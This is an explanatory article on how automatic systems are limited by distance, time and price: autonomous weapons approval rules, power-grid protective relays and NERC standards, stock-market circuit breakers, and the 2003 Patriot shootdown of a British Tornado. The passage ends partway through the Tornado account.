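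Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that operators have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defenses. The exemption is easy to justify. In the earlier example of a missile traveling at 900 meters per second, the crew had to detect it and launch within eight seconds to have a second chance to stop it, so a compulsory five-second wait would use up most of that time.

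The directive may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the 2023 version as the latest in March. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for a review every year and gave the Pentagon until September 3 to issue an update, but no new version appears to be public. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research center CSIS, says the update should cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that strike those targets. Aegis shows why this matters, because its rules for firing are in the ship's computers, not its missiles.

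### Moving responsibility to programs and maps

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, thinks the law should attach responsibility to decisions that commanders still have time to make. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, August 2026), he argues that a person can approve each attack only with a working communications link, enough time, and attention to spare. In Ukraine, jamming and large numbers of drones have often made this impossible. He also argues that an operator who approves a machine's targets in a few seconds is often just accepting the machine's judgment.

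According to CSIS, a typical drone strike in Ukraine still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack, and neither side has fielded a drone that can carry out an entire mission alone. Carey therefore goes too far when he calls the requirement for approval "effectively dead." His argument better describes what happens when the link fails or the targets come too fast.

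Carey would hold commanders responsible for two earlier decisions. The first is which program to use, meaning the types of target a system may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do without approval. His model is Aegis, which is used on warships. A warship moves slowly and mostly defends itself, so its commander usually has time to change the program. An attack drone, however, might cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight. A program cautious enough for the village would be too restrictive for the empty ground, and jamming might prevent anyone from changing it on the way.

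Carey proposes that commanders map the battlefield into areas, judge the risk in each, and set the maximum autonomy allowed there for a fixed period. Each weapon would have a certified rating. In an area with no civilians or friendly troops, a highly rated drone could attack a defined type of target by itself. Near a hospital, it might need a higher rating or a person's approval. The drone would carry the map from launch and follow it using an onboard clock and motion sensors, so it would need no radio link to obey the limits. When the period ended, it would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new map.

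Militaries already use areas and time windows to control fire. Carey proposes tying these to levels of autonomy and recording who drew each boundary, when, and how long it applied. After a mistaken attack, investigators could then check whether the commander had judged the area correctly and whether the weapon's rating was justified.

The weak point is that people move. A car at 60 kilometers an hour crosses an area five kilometers wide in five minutes, so an area that was empty at noon may have a family in it ten minutes later. Shorter periods reduce the risk, but commanders have to redraw the map more often. Motion sensors also drift, so a drone that has lost satellite navigation may be on the wrong side of a line. Carey would not certify a drone for an area if its position were too uncertain. He also accepts that commanders will sometimes misjudge an area, and calls keeping the map correct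 "the real work."

Carey expects AI to become better than people at judging areas in real time, and would welcome maps that AI drafts and a commander approves. But he also says the right program for a swarm of drones can change "block by block and hour by hour." A commander who had to approve hundreds of AI-drawn areas within an hour would have little time to judge each one, much like the operator who approves targets in seconds, so the maps could recreate the problem Carey set out to solve. His proposal therefore depends on keeping the areas few enough, and the periods long enough, for someone to examine them properly, but this makes the map less accurate.

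International rules may eventually settle some of these questions. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to begin drafting rules. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Many governments want a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia have resisted one.

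## Limits of distance and delay: protective relays

Carey's proposed map would limit a weapon by place and time. Utilities have long limited protective relays in a similar way, and their task is easier because power lines don't move. Engineers set how far along the line each relay may respond to a fault (its reach) and how long it must wait before tripping (its delay).

Together, these limits produce selectivity, which means that the relay nearest a fault acts first and others act only if it fails. Many relays, some miles away, may detect the same short circuit. If they all tripped, one lightning strike could black out a region. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability rules for the continent's main power grids. *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*, a mandatory NERC standard, quotes an engineering guide that describes the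 aim as a set sequence of relay operations that disconnects as few customers and as little equipment as possible.

### Measuring distance with voltage and current

A power line opposes alternating current in proportion to its length. Engineers call this opposition impedance and measure it in ohms. A distance relay compares the voltage at its end of the line with the current flowing into the line:

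apparent impedance = voltage ÷ current

Suppose a 230,000-volt line has an impedance of 0.8 ohms per mile. In normal use, the relay might measure about 133,000 volts between one wire and the ground and a current of 800 amps, which gives 166 ohms. During a short circuit, it might measure 48,000 volts and 6,000 amps, which gives 8 ohms, so the fault is about 10 miles away.

Current alone is a poor guide to distance because it also depends on how many generators are running. If half the generation behind this relay were out of service, the same fault might draw only 3,660 amps. But the voltage at the relay would fall to about 29,300 volts, so the ratio would still be 8 ohms. The impedance is only "apparent" because things other than distance can change it. An electric arc, for example, adds resistance and makes the fault seem farther away.

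A relay can check whether a fault is within reach without doing the division. GE Vernova's *The Art and Science of Distance Protection* (2025) describes a method in which the relay multiplies the current I by its reach setting Z and subtracts the measured voltage V. If the angle between IZ − V and V is 90 degrees or less, the fault is within reach. With a reach of 16 ohms, IZ − V for the fault above is 96,000 − 48,000 = 48,000 volts. This is positive, so the angle is zero and the relay trips. For a fault beyond 16 ohms, V is larger than IZ, so the angle is 180 degrees and the relay does not trip. The test also rules out faults behind the relay, because the current then flows in the other direction.

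### Three zones on two lines

Consider a 20-ohm line from substation A to substation B, followed by a 30-ohm line from B to C. Each line has a relay and a breaker at both ends, and both breakers must open to disconnect it. The relay at A, facing B, has three zones:

| Zone | Reach from A | Area covered | Deliberate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 ohms | 80% of the first line | None |
| 2 | 24 ohms | All of the first line and the start of the second | 0.4 seconds |
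| 3 | 56 ohms | Both lines and a little beyond | 1 second |

The other relays follow the same rules, so zone 1 covers 24 ohms for each relay on the second line. Here is what happens after faults in three places, if no other generators feed current into B:

| Fault | Relay at A | Other relays |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ohms from A | Trips at once in zone 1 | The relay at B, facing A, also trips at once |
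| 18 ohms from A | Trips after 0.4 seconds in zone 2 | The relay at B, facing A, trips at once |
| 30 ohms from A, on the second line | Starts its zone 3 timer, then resets | The relays at both ends of the second line trip at once |

In the last case, if a breaker on the second line fails to open, current keeps flowing and the timer at A keeps running. After one second, the relay at A disconnects the first line too, unless other backup has already cleared the fault.

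Zone 1 stops short of B because no measurement is exact. There are errors in the transformers that supply the relay's readings, in the relay itself and in the figure that engineers use for the line's impedance. If zone 1 reached the full 20 ohms, a reading 3 percent too low could make a fault slightly beyond B appear to be on the first line, and the relay at A would disconnect a healthy line. With a reach of 16 ohms, the reading would have to be at least 20 percent too low for this to happen. A GE relay manual, *Distance Elements (Stepped Distance Scheme)*, lists the relay's own error as below 5 percent, which leaves room for the other errors. *Security Criterion for Distance Zone 1 Applications in High SIR Systems*, a paper from the engineering association CIGRE, gives a method for weighing a longer reach against such errors.

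Zone 2 covers the end of the line that zone 1 leaves out. To do so reliably, it has to extend past B, so it overlaps with the next line. Suppose a fault occurs 22 ohms from A, just beyond B. The relay at B can clear it in less than a tenth of a second, before the 0.4-second delay at A ends. Without that delay, customers could lose both lines.

Zone 3 ends at 56 ohms, 36 ohms past B, because zone 2 of the relay at B also ends there. *Application Considerations for Local and Remote Breaker Failure Protection* (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, 2025) compares two utilities whose practices differ, Xcel Energy and Great River Energy. For these two lines, Xcel's formula would give a minimum reach of 53 ohms, and the method Great River prefers would give 62.5 ohms. The delay for such a zone is typically 45 to 90 cycles, or 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. Xcel calculates it by adding a small margin to the time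 that closer protection needs, including a second attempt if the first breaker fails.

The relay's authority therefore covers a short distance when it acts instantly, and a longer distance only after a delay. Zone 1 needs no delay because any fault within its reach is on the relay's own line. Zones 2 and 3 include equipment that other relays protect, so the relay at A must wait to give those relays time to clear the fault first.

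A short reach does not protect against a completely wrong reading. If a fuse blows in the circuit that supplies the voltage reading, the relay may measure zero volts, which looks like a fault right beside it. GE Vernova advises blocking the distance zones when this happens.

Power swings can also make a relay trip when there is no fault. When two groups of generators fall fully out of step, the voltage at a point between them drops to zero, as it would in a short circuit. Tziouvaras explains that zone 1 is the most likely to trip by mistake, because it has no deliberate delay, while a swing often passes before the timers of the other zones run out. Some relays try to tell swings from faults by timing how fast the impedance changes, since a fault changes it almost instantly. In one event that Tziouvaras analyzes, this check correctly kept zone 1 from tripping during the first swing, but the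 next swing was faster and the relay tripped.

### Covering a whole line without delay

The 0.4-second delay in zone 2 can be too long. In the earlier example, a generator near a fault fell out of step after about a quarter of a second. Utilities therefore often connect the relays at the two ends of an important line so that they can quickly clear a fault anywhere on it.

In one common arrangement, each relay uses its zone 2 reach but trips without delay only if the other relay also detects a fault in the direction of the line. Both relays detect the fault at 18 ohms in that direction, so both trip immediately. The fault at 22 ohms is behind the relay at B that faces A, so that relay does not send the signal that would let the relay at A trip immediately, and the relay at A waits as usual.

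In a blocking scheme, the relay at A instead trips quickly unless it receives a signal that the fault is beyond B. GE Vernova notes that this is faster, but that losing the communications channel leads to unnecessary trips.

Differential protection compares the current entering the line at one end with the current leaving at the other, so it doesn't need to estimate distance. The two currents should match, apart from small measurement errors and the line's own charging current. A large difference means that current is escaping between the two ends. The current sensors mark the exact boundary of the protected zone. Tziouvaras describes modern versions as immune to power swings. But this method covers only the equipment between the sensors, so it offers no backup if a relay on the next line fails.

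Both methods let a relay act quickly over a longer distance by adding evidence from a second measurement at the far end of the line.

### When a breaker does not open

A breaker can stick even when the relay sends a correct trip signal, so breaker-failure protection starts a timer when a relay orders a breaker to open. If current is still flowing when the timer runs out, the protection opens the surrounding breakers. Mulawarman and colleagues give a typical delay of 6 to 12 cycles, or 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. For a breaker that normally takes three cycles, Xcel allows seven, which is twice the normal time plus one cycle.

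The backup disconnects more equipment than the original trip would have. In a simple substation, one stuck breaker can require opening every other breaker connected to the same set of conductors. Requiring both a trip order and a continuing current makes it less likely that a stray signal will trigger the backup by mistake.

At many larger substations, two lines share a breaker. If the shared breaker at B sticks, opening the others at B cannot separate the first line from the second, so the breaker at A has to open as well. Both utilities prefer to send a trip signal to the far substation over a communications link. Without one, zone 3 at A has to clear the fault, which is harder than the earlier example suggests.

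Suppose the fault is at the far end of the second line, 50 ohms from A, and other generators feed as much current into B as arrives from A. The second line then carries twice the current I that the relay at A measures. The voltage at A is 20 × I + 30 × 2I, so the apparent impedance is 80 ohms. That is beyond the 56-ohm reach, so the relay does nothing. Engineers call this the infeed effect.

When the other breakers at B open, the extra current stops, so the apparent impedance falls to 50 ohms and zone 3 can begin timing. Great River prefers to rely on this sequence because it keeps the reach short and the settings simple. But if the substation's battery fails completely, its relays and breakers cannot operate, the extra current continues, and the relay at A may never trip.

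The two utilities weigh this risk differently. Xcel sets zone 3 as a backup even where a communications link exists, and tries to cover as much as is reasonable. Great River uses it only on such shared-breaker layouts without a link, or on lines with three ends. It considers total battery failure rare and human errors in calculating complicated settings far more common. Xcel's choice protects better against a dead substation, but a longer reach makes a relay more likely to trip on heavy load when there is no fault. Zone 3 relays did this in the North American blackout of 2003, and a NERC standard now restricts their settings.

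### Acting for the whole grid

Relays may disconnect every fault correctly and still leave the grid without enough power. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. At first, it falls at this rate:

rate of fall = (missing power ÷ generators' total rating) × frequency ÷ 2H

As before, H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning rotors could supply the generators' full output. Suppose customers want 10,000 megawatts and the remaining generators, all at full output, can supply only 7,500. With an H of 4 seconds and a normal frequency of 60 hertz, the frequency starts to fall by 2.5 hertz per second and reaches 59.5 hertz in a fifth of a second.

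Underfrequency load shedding disconnects customers in blocks as the frequency falls. A program might cut off 7 percent of demand at 59.5 hertz and another 7 percent at each of several lower frequencies. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners to design programs like this one for a shortage of up to 25 percent of demand. In simulations, the frequency must stay within set limits for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz. There is an upper limit because cutting off too many customers would make the generators speed up.

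A load-shedding relay cannot detect where the shortage began, so it may black out a neighborhood hundreds of miles from the power plant that failed. It gets this broad authority only when the frequency has already fallen well below normal, which means the grid's other controls have not made up the shortage. Each further block of load is disconnected only if the earlier ones were not enough. The standard calls the programs "last resort system preservation measures."

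The order in which equipment disconnects matters here too. Generators have their own underfrequency relays, which protect turbines from damage. If those relays trip too early, they remove power just as the grid is cutting demand to match supply. Tziouvaras notes that poorly coordinated generator trips made load shedding less effective in 2003. Planners must now include such early trips in their simulations, which they repeat at least every five years. They must also review the load-shedding program's performance within a year of an event that triggers it.

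Remedial action schemes respond to specific events that engineers have studied in advance. For example, a hydroelectric plant might send 2,000 megawatts over two lines that can each carry 1,400. If one line trips, the scheme could immediately disconnect 600 megawatts of generation, before the other line overloads. Other schemes disconnect customers or rearrange the connections between lines.

Unlike the distance zones, these schemes can act both quickly and over a wide area. They often cannot wait for other equipment to act, so their safety depends on a narrow trigger and on the studies behind it. If the hydroelectric plant later gained a third line, the old scheme might disconnect generators for no reason.

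NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires planners to evaluate these schemes and report any deficiencies. If one component fails when a scheme should operate, the grid must still meet the performance standard for the event that the scheme was built for. Schemes with "limited impact" are exempt from this rule. To qualify, a scheme must not be able to cause or contribute to a cascade, voltage collapse or similar instability, whether it acts by mistake or fails to act.

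Federal regulators had to push for consistent rules. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, write that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) criticized three early NERC standards as "fill in the blank" rules and ruled them unenforceable. FERC (2017) later approved the current standard, which created a continent-wide review program.

### Who sets and checks the limits

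The company that owns a relay chooses its settings. Under NERC's coordination standard, its engineers first check the computer model of the grid that they use to calculate the current different faults would produce. They then work out the settings, and the company has them reviewed before use, for example by a colleague or a checking program.

Where two companies' equipment meets, the owner must also send the proposed settings to its neighbor. The neighbor must reply, either naming a problem or confirming that it found none, and the owner must address any problem before applying the settings. The companies may agree to leave some problems unsolved if their engineers judge this acceptable. If someone has to replace a failed relay in a hurry, the owner must tell the neighbor about any changed settings.

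A correct relay setting can become wrong when the grid around it changes. A new power plant near B, for instance, would add to the infeed and raise the impedance that the relay at A measures. For relays whose settings depend on fault current, companies must therefore either do a new coordination study at least every six calendar years, or compare fault currents within the same period and do a new study where the current has changed by 15 percent or more. These are minimum requirements, and six years is a long time for a grid that is changing quickly.

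Another NERC standard covers maintenance. A relay may go years without a fault to respond to, and a defect could go unnoticed until one occurs. Technicians can test the relay by feeding in artificial currents and voltages and checking that it sends a trip signal when it should.

FERC made the coordination standard mandatory in the United States with *Order No. 847* (2018). Such rules change slowly. *Reliability Standards*, a list from the Canadian regulator New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board with entries from August 2026, shows the coordination standard still in its first version, PRC-027-1. The latest versions of the maintenance and load shedding standards are PRC-005-6 and PRC-006-5. In August, NERC's standards committee stopped revising both and planned to reconsider the projects under a new process, according to Mali (2026) in *Reliability Compliance Update*.

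Large data centers have become a new coordination problem because they can disconnect from the grid by themselves. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia tripped offline, removing 3.8 gigawatts of demand, Howland reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). PJM, the region's grid operator, called it the largest such event in its history and began considering "ride-through" rules, which would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

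Mali describes a separate draft NERC standard that would extend protection coordination to data centers. It was one of three new standards for large computing sites, which passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They would apply to sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals for large computing sites to FERC (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

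## Limits of price and time: trading halts

American stock exchanges use two kinds of automatic halt. A market-wide halt stops all trading when share prices have fallen far enough since the previous day's close. A rule called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) pauses trading in a single stock when its price moves too fast.

### Halting the whole market

The market-wide rule follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. It has three levels, which the exchanges convert into index values each day, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a U.S. government page for investors. If the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, today's levels are:

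| Level | Fall | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the index recovers after a Level 1 halt and then falls 7 percent again, trading continues. The 3:25 cutoff keeps a short halt from running into the 4 p.m. close.

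The exchanges originally set these thresholds as a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, so the rule grew stricter as share prices rose. In 1988, the first threshold was 250 points, or about 12 percent of the index. On October 27, 1997, a fall of 350 points, by then only 4.5 percent, stopped trading for half an hour. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the fall reached 550 points and the exchanges closed early. That was the only day with a market-wide halt before 2020, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*.

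Regulators then approved wider thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent. They were concerned that the old thresholds stopped trading too quickly and might cause panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. The current thresholds date from 2013.

### A $100 stock under Limit Up-Limit Down

For a large company, the permitted range is usually 5 percent either side of the reference price, the stock's average over the previous five minutes. Here is how a pause might unfold for a $100 stock:

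| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | The reference price is $100, so trades may take place between $95 and $105. |
| 10:14:20 | The lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to $95. A 15-second limit state begins. |
| 10:14:35 | Some of the shares offered at $95 are still unsold. The listing exchange declares a five-minute pause. |
| 10:19:35 | The exchange matches the waiting orders in an auction, at $93. |
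| Afterwards | The new reference price is $93, so the range becomes $88.35 to $97.65. |

Traders usually fill or cancel such orders in time. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, so about one limit state in nine led to a pause. The median day had 37 pauses across more than 10,000 stocks and funds.

Because the range follows a recent average, a slow fall never triggers a pause, however large. If a stock falls by $1 a minute, its five-minute average is about $2.50 above its current price. The reference price changes only when the new figure would differ by at least 1 percent, which can add up to another dollar to the gap. The gap still stays under 5 percent, so the stock could drop from $100 to $80 in 20 minutes without entering a limit state. At $3 a minute, it would reach the edge of the range in less than two minutes. The market-wide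 rule instead compares the index with a fixed price, the previous day's close, so a 7 percent fall triggers it whether the fall took five minutes or five hours.

The width of the range depends on the stock. Tier 1 contains stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large companies, and heavily traded funds. Most other stocks are in Tier 2, where the range is 10 percent in either direction for stocks above $3. Fewer people trade these stocks, so an order of ordinary size can move the price further, and Tier 1's 5 percent range would cause many needless pauses. In 2025, second-by-second price changes were almost three times as large for Tier 2 companies as for Tier 1 companies. According to the annual report's figures, a Tier 2 company's stock was more than ten times as likely to enter a pause on a given day, even with a range twice as wide. The range is 20 percent in both tiers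 for stocks between 75 cents and $3, because one cent is 1 percent of the price of a $1 stock.

The range also depends on the time of day. Prices naturally move more at the start and end of trading, according to an NYSE fact sheet on an earlier version of the rule, and the exchanges used to double the range during both periods. They now double it only in the last 25 minutes of trading, for Tier 1 stocks and stocks under $3.

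### What a pause is for

One purpose of a halt is to give people time to find mistakes. A trader who typed an extra zero, or a broker whose program is sending unintended orders, may need a few minutes to notice and cancel the orders.

A halt also gives buyers time to arrive. At any moment, the orders waiting on an exchange come from a small part of the investors who might buy at a lower price. A pension fund willing to buy a sound company's shares at 10 percent off may need 15 minutes to check the news and get approval.

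The third purpose is to give brokers time to collect cash from investors who bought shares with borrowed money. Suppose an investor holds $100,000 of shares, bought with $60,000 of borrowed money, and the broker requires the investor's own stake to be at least 40 percent. After a 7 percent fall, the shares are worth $93,000 and the stake is $33,000, or 35 percent. The investor can restore it to 40 percent by sending $4,200 in cash. If the cash doesn't arrive in time, the broker has to sell $10,500 of shares, which pushes prices down further and puts other borrowers in the same position. *Critical Market Crashes*, a review of research on crashes, lists time to reach clients and collect such payments among the main arguments for halts.

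The same review lists the objections that a halt stops some people from selling when they need to and delays the market in finding a new price. If a company has really lost a fifth of its value, a pause only postpones the loss. The review also notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts during the 1987 crash and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against halts, since those countries differed in many other ways, but it counts against any claim that halts reliably prevent crashes.

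### The magnet effect

A more serious objection is that halts may cause the falls they are meant to interrupt. The magnet effect is the claim that traders rush to sell as prices approach a threshold because they fear being unable to sell once trading stops. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes traders accepting a worse price to avoid being stuck with their shares.

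Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how this could happen even among calm, well-informed investors. In their mathematical model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to hold more shares. The optimists can manage this debt as long as they can sell when prices fall. They can't sell during a halt, so they sell shares beforehand to reduce their borrowing, and the pessimists will buy only at a lower price. MIT Sloan explains that the researchers isolated the halt's effect by running the same model with and without it. With the halt, prices were generally lower and swung more sharply near the threshold, which made reaching it more likely.

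They also found support for these predictions in market data. But their model does not imply that exchanges should abolish halts, because halts can raise or lower investors' overall welfare, depending on why they trade.

On January 4, 2016, China's first trading day under a new rule for trading halts, the country's main index of large companies fell 5 percent, which triggered a 15-minute halt. About six minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent and the market closed for the day. On January 7 the same thing happened much faster: the first halt came 12 minutes after the opening, and the index reached the second threshold after only about two more minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

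The two thresholds were very close together. When trading resumed at 5 percent down, a further fall of 2.1 percent would prevent everyone from selling until the next day. After a Level 1 halt in the United States, prices have to fall another 6.5 percent to cause a second halt, which lasts only 15 minutes. Investors in China therefore had much more reason to sell quickly.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examined both days and found that the halts delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a few stocks that rose during the collapse and hit their own daily price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3 percentage points of a market-wide halt. This suggests that buyers hurried too, though a few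 unusual stocks cannot show how most investors behaved. The selling also had other causes, since Shanghai's main index fell more than 10 percent further by the end of January, after the rule was gone.

### Four halts in March 2020

The United States had four market-wide halts in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. All were at Level 1.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous day |
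|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

At the SEC's request, the exchanges and industry advisers studied the four days of halts. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and the SEC made the rule permanent the next year. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges examined detailed records of trades and quotes from the same days. They found that selling pressure eased on average after trading resumed, and that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trades just before a halt, which is the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.

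Both studies came from organizations with an interest in the answer, since exchanges run the halts and the WFE represents exchanges. The four days are also a poor test of whether investors rush to sell as a halt approaches. Prices took a long time to reach the threshold only on March 18. The other three halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on March 16 came after about a second. Investors had decided overnight to sell, so they had almost no time to rush before those halts.

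Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, questions whether the market needed so many pauses that month, when the bad news was real. On three of the four days, the index closed below its level when trading halted, which fits his view that the halts interrupted a justified fall. But nobody knows how far it would have fallen without them.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The bad news that pushes a price toward a threshold also makes people sell faster and prices swing more, whether or not a halt is ahead. To separate the effect of the news from the effect of an approaching halt, a researcher would need a similar day on which the threshold was at a different level, and there are very few such days. Even for March 2020, *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes only nine halts across six countries.

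Studying only the days when trading halted can create a false magnet effect. Even a price moved by coin tosses would fall just before every halt, because it has to fall to reach the threshold. A fair test has to include the days when the price came close to the threshold and then turned back.

Limits on single stocks produce many more cases than market-wide halts do, but the results conflict. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* reports that trading calmed down near the limit. It also describes research on the Tehran exchange that found a magnet effect, to which large institutions contributed more than other investors. These findings may not apply to a market-wide halt, because an investor who cannot sell one stock can usually sell another. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, attribute much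 of the uncertainty to scarce data and problems of method.

The magnet effect is therefore plausible and probably contributed to China's failure, but nobody has shown that it is strong under the present American thresholds. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that the effect would be weaker if exchanges halted trading when volatility, rather than price, reached a set level. Traders would then have no fixed price at which to expect a halt.

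### Autumn 2026 and overnight trading

The American market fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 but did not come close to a market-wide halt. On November 5, the S&P 500 closed down 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). It would have needed to fall another 2.7 percent from that close to reach Level 1. The index had come nearer on April 4, 2025, when it closed down 6 percent after President Trump announced new tariffs.

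LULD had no substantive changes in 2025, and its operating committee saw no need to adjust the daytime ranges. The main change since then has been the expansion of overnight trading. In April 2026, the SEC allowed Nasdaq to extend trading from 16 to 23 hours a day, five days a week, after similar approvals for the exchanges 24X and NYSE Arca (Arnold & Porter, *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours*, 2026). Five exchanges began trading overnight on December 6 (Lyudvig, *23/5 Trading Goes Live as Exchanges Compete for Overnight Liquidity*, 2026).

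Overnight trading through brokerages and banks made up only 0.8 percent of the total in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). With so few orders waiting, one large order can move a price a lot.

The SEC approved separate overnight price limits in August, in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). From 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., the limits are fixed, generally at 20 percent below the lower of two prices and 20 percent above the higher. The two prices are the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., which is included so that the limits reflect news from the early evening. If a stock closes at $100 and falls to $90 by 7:45 after poor results, its limits are $72 and $120.

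At night, exchanges must block trades outside the price range, but reaching a limit does not automatically pause trading. Staff at the listing exchange decide whether to halt the stock, for example because orders keep arriving beyond the limit. They have time to decide because trades outside the range are already blocked. A halt lasts until the overnight session ends, because a five-minute pause at 2 a.m. would attract few buyers.

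The new limits leave gaps from 4 to 9:30 a.m. and from 4 to 8 p.m., when neither set of price ranges applies. The exchanges chose to end the overnight limits at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results before the market opens, and prices may need to move far in response. Market-wide halts do not apply overnight because they depend on the index's fall during regular trading hours, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes. If bad news breaks at midnight, a stock can fall 20 percent before the overnight limit stops it, then fall further from 4 a.m.

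The exchanges chose 20 percent largely because private overnight trading venues already used it. The exchanges call the limits temporary and plan to propose permanent ones after studying how overnight trading works. Their first report on a full quarter will cover January to March 2027.

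## Failing to act and acting wrongly

The 20 percent overnight limits on American stocks will block some sound trades and let some bad ones through. Tighter limits would block more of both. Every automatic trigger involves a similar tradeoff, because it can miss a real danger or respond to one that isn't there.

Protection engineers use "dependability" for the likelihood that a system acts when it should, and "security" for the likelihood that it does not act when it should not. Security in this sense is unrelated to hacking. A failure of either kind is a misoperation, and NERC also counts trips that are too slow.

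Improving one often worsens the other because harmless and dangerous events can produce similar measurements. In the earlier example of a 20-ohm power line, the relay at A had an instant reach of 16 ohms. With a reach of 19 ohms, it would be more dependable and could instantly clear faults on 95 percent of the line instead of 80 percent. But it would also be less secure, because a reading only 5 percent too low, rather than 20 percent, could make it trip for a fault on the next line.

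### Letting relays vote

Utilities can improve on a single relay by installing several on the same line and combining their outputs, which engineers call voting. Suppose each relay misses 1 percent of the faults on its own line and trips falsely for 1 percent of the faults on neighboring lines. Suppose also that the relays' errors are independent of each other. If either of two relays can open the breaker, the pair misses a fault only when both relays miss it:

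0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

But it trips falsely whenever at least one of them does:

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or 199 in 10,000

Requiring both relays to agree swaps these two figures. With three relays, any two of which must agree, an error requires at least two relays to be wrong at once:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

| Relays needed to trip | Missed faults per 10,000 | False trips per 10,000 |
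|---|---|---|
| One relay alone | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two | 1 | 199 |
| Both of two | 199 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 |

Two-of-three voting makes both kinds of error more than 30 times rarer, but it requires a third relay and a way to combine the outputs, which can itself fail. Many utilities instead put two relays on an important line and let either one trip it. They accept more false trips so that they miss almost no faults.

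These figures hold only if the relays' errors are independent. Suppose one error in ten has a cause that affects every relay on the line. A single relay would still miss 100 faults in 10,000, but all the relays would miss 10 of those together. Two-of-three voting would then miss about 12 faults instead of 3, and adding more relays could not bring the number below 10.

A wrong setting can make several relays err in the same way. Suppose an engineer means to enter a reach of 16 ohms, types 26, and copies the settings to all three relays at A. A fault 22 ohms away is on the next line, but all three relays will trip for it at once. Voting does not prevent this, because all three relays have the same wrong setting. Using relays from different makers, or relays that work by different methods, makes a shared error less likely, especially if different people calculate the settings. Even then, the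 relays may depend on the same battery and breaker.

### The loss of a British Tornado

The safeguards that protect friendly aircraft from air defenses can also fail from a shared cause. In the first days of the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a U.S. Army Patriot missile hit the second jet at about 18,000 feet, killing its pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found.

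The Patriot battery's main task was to protect troops from ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as one of these missiles, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile, following their rules of engagement for self-defense.

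The computer identified missiles partly by their flight path. Because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, they were so broad that a jet descending toward a runway met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

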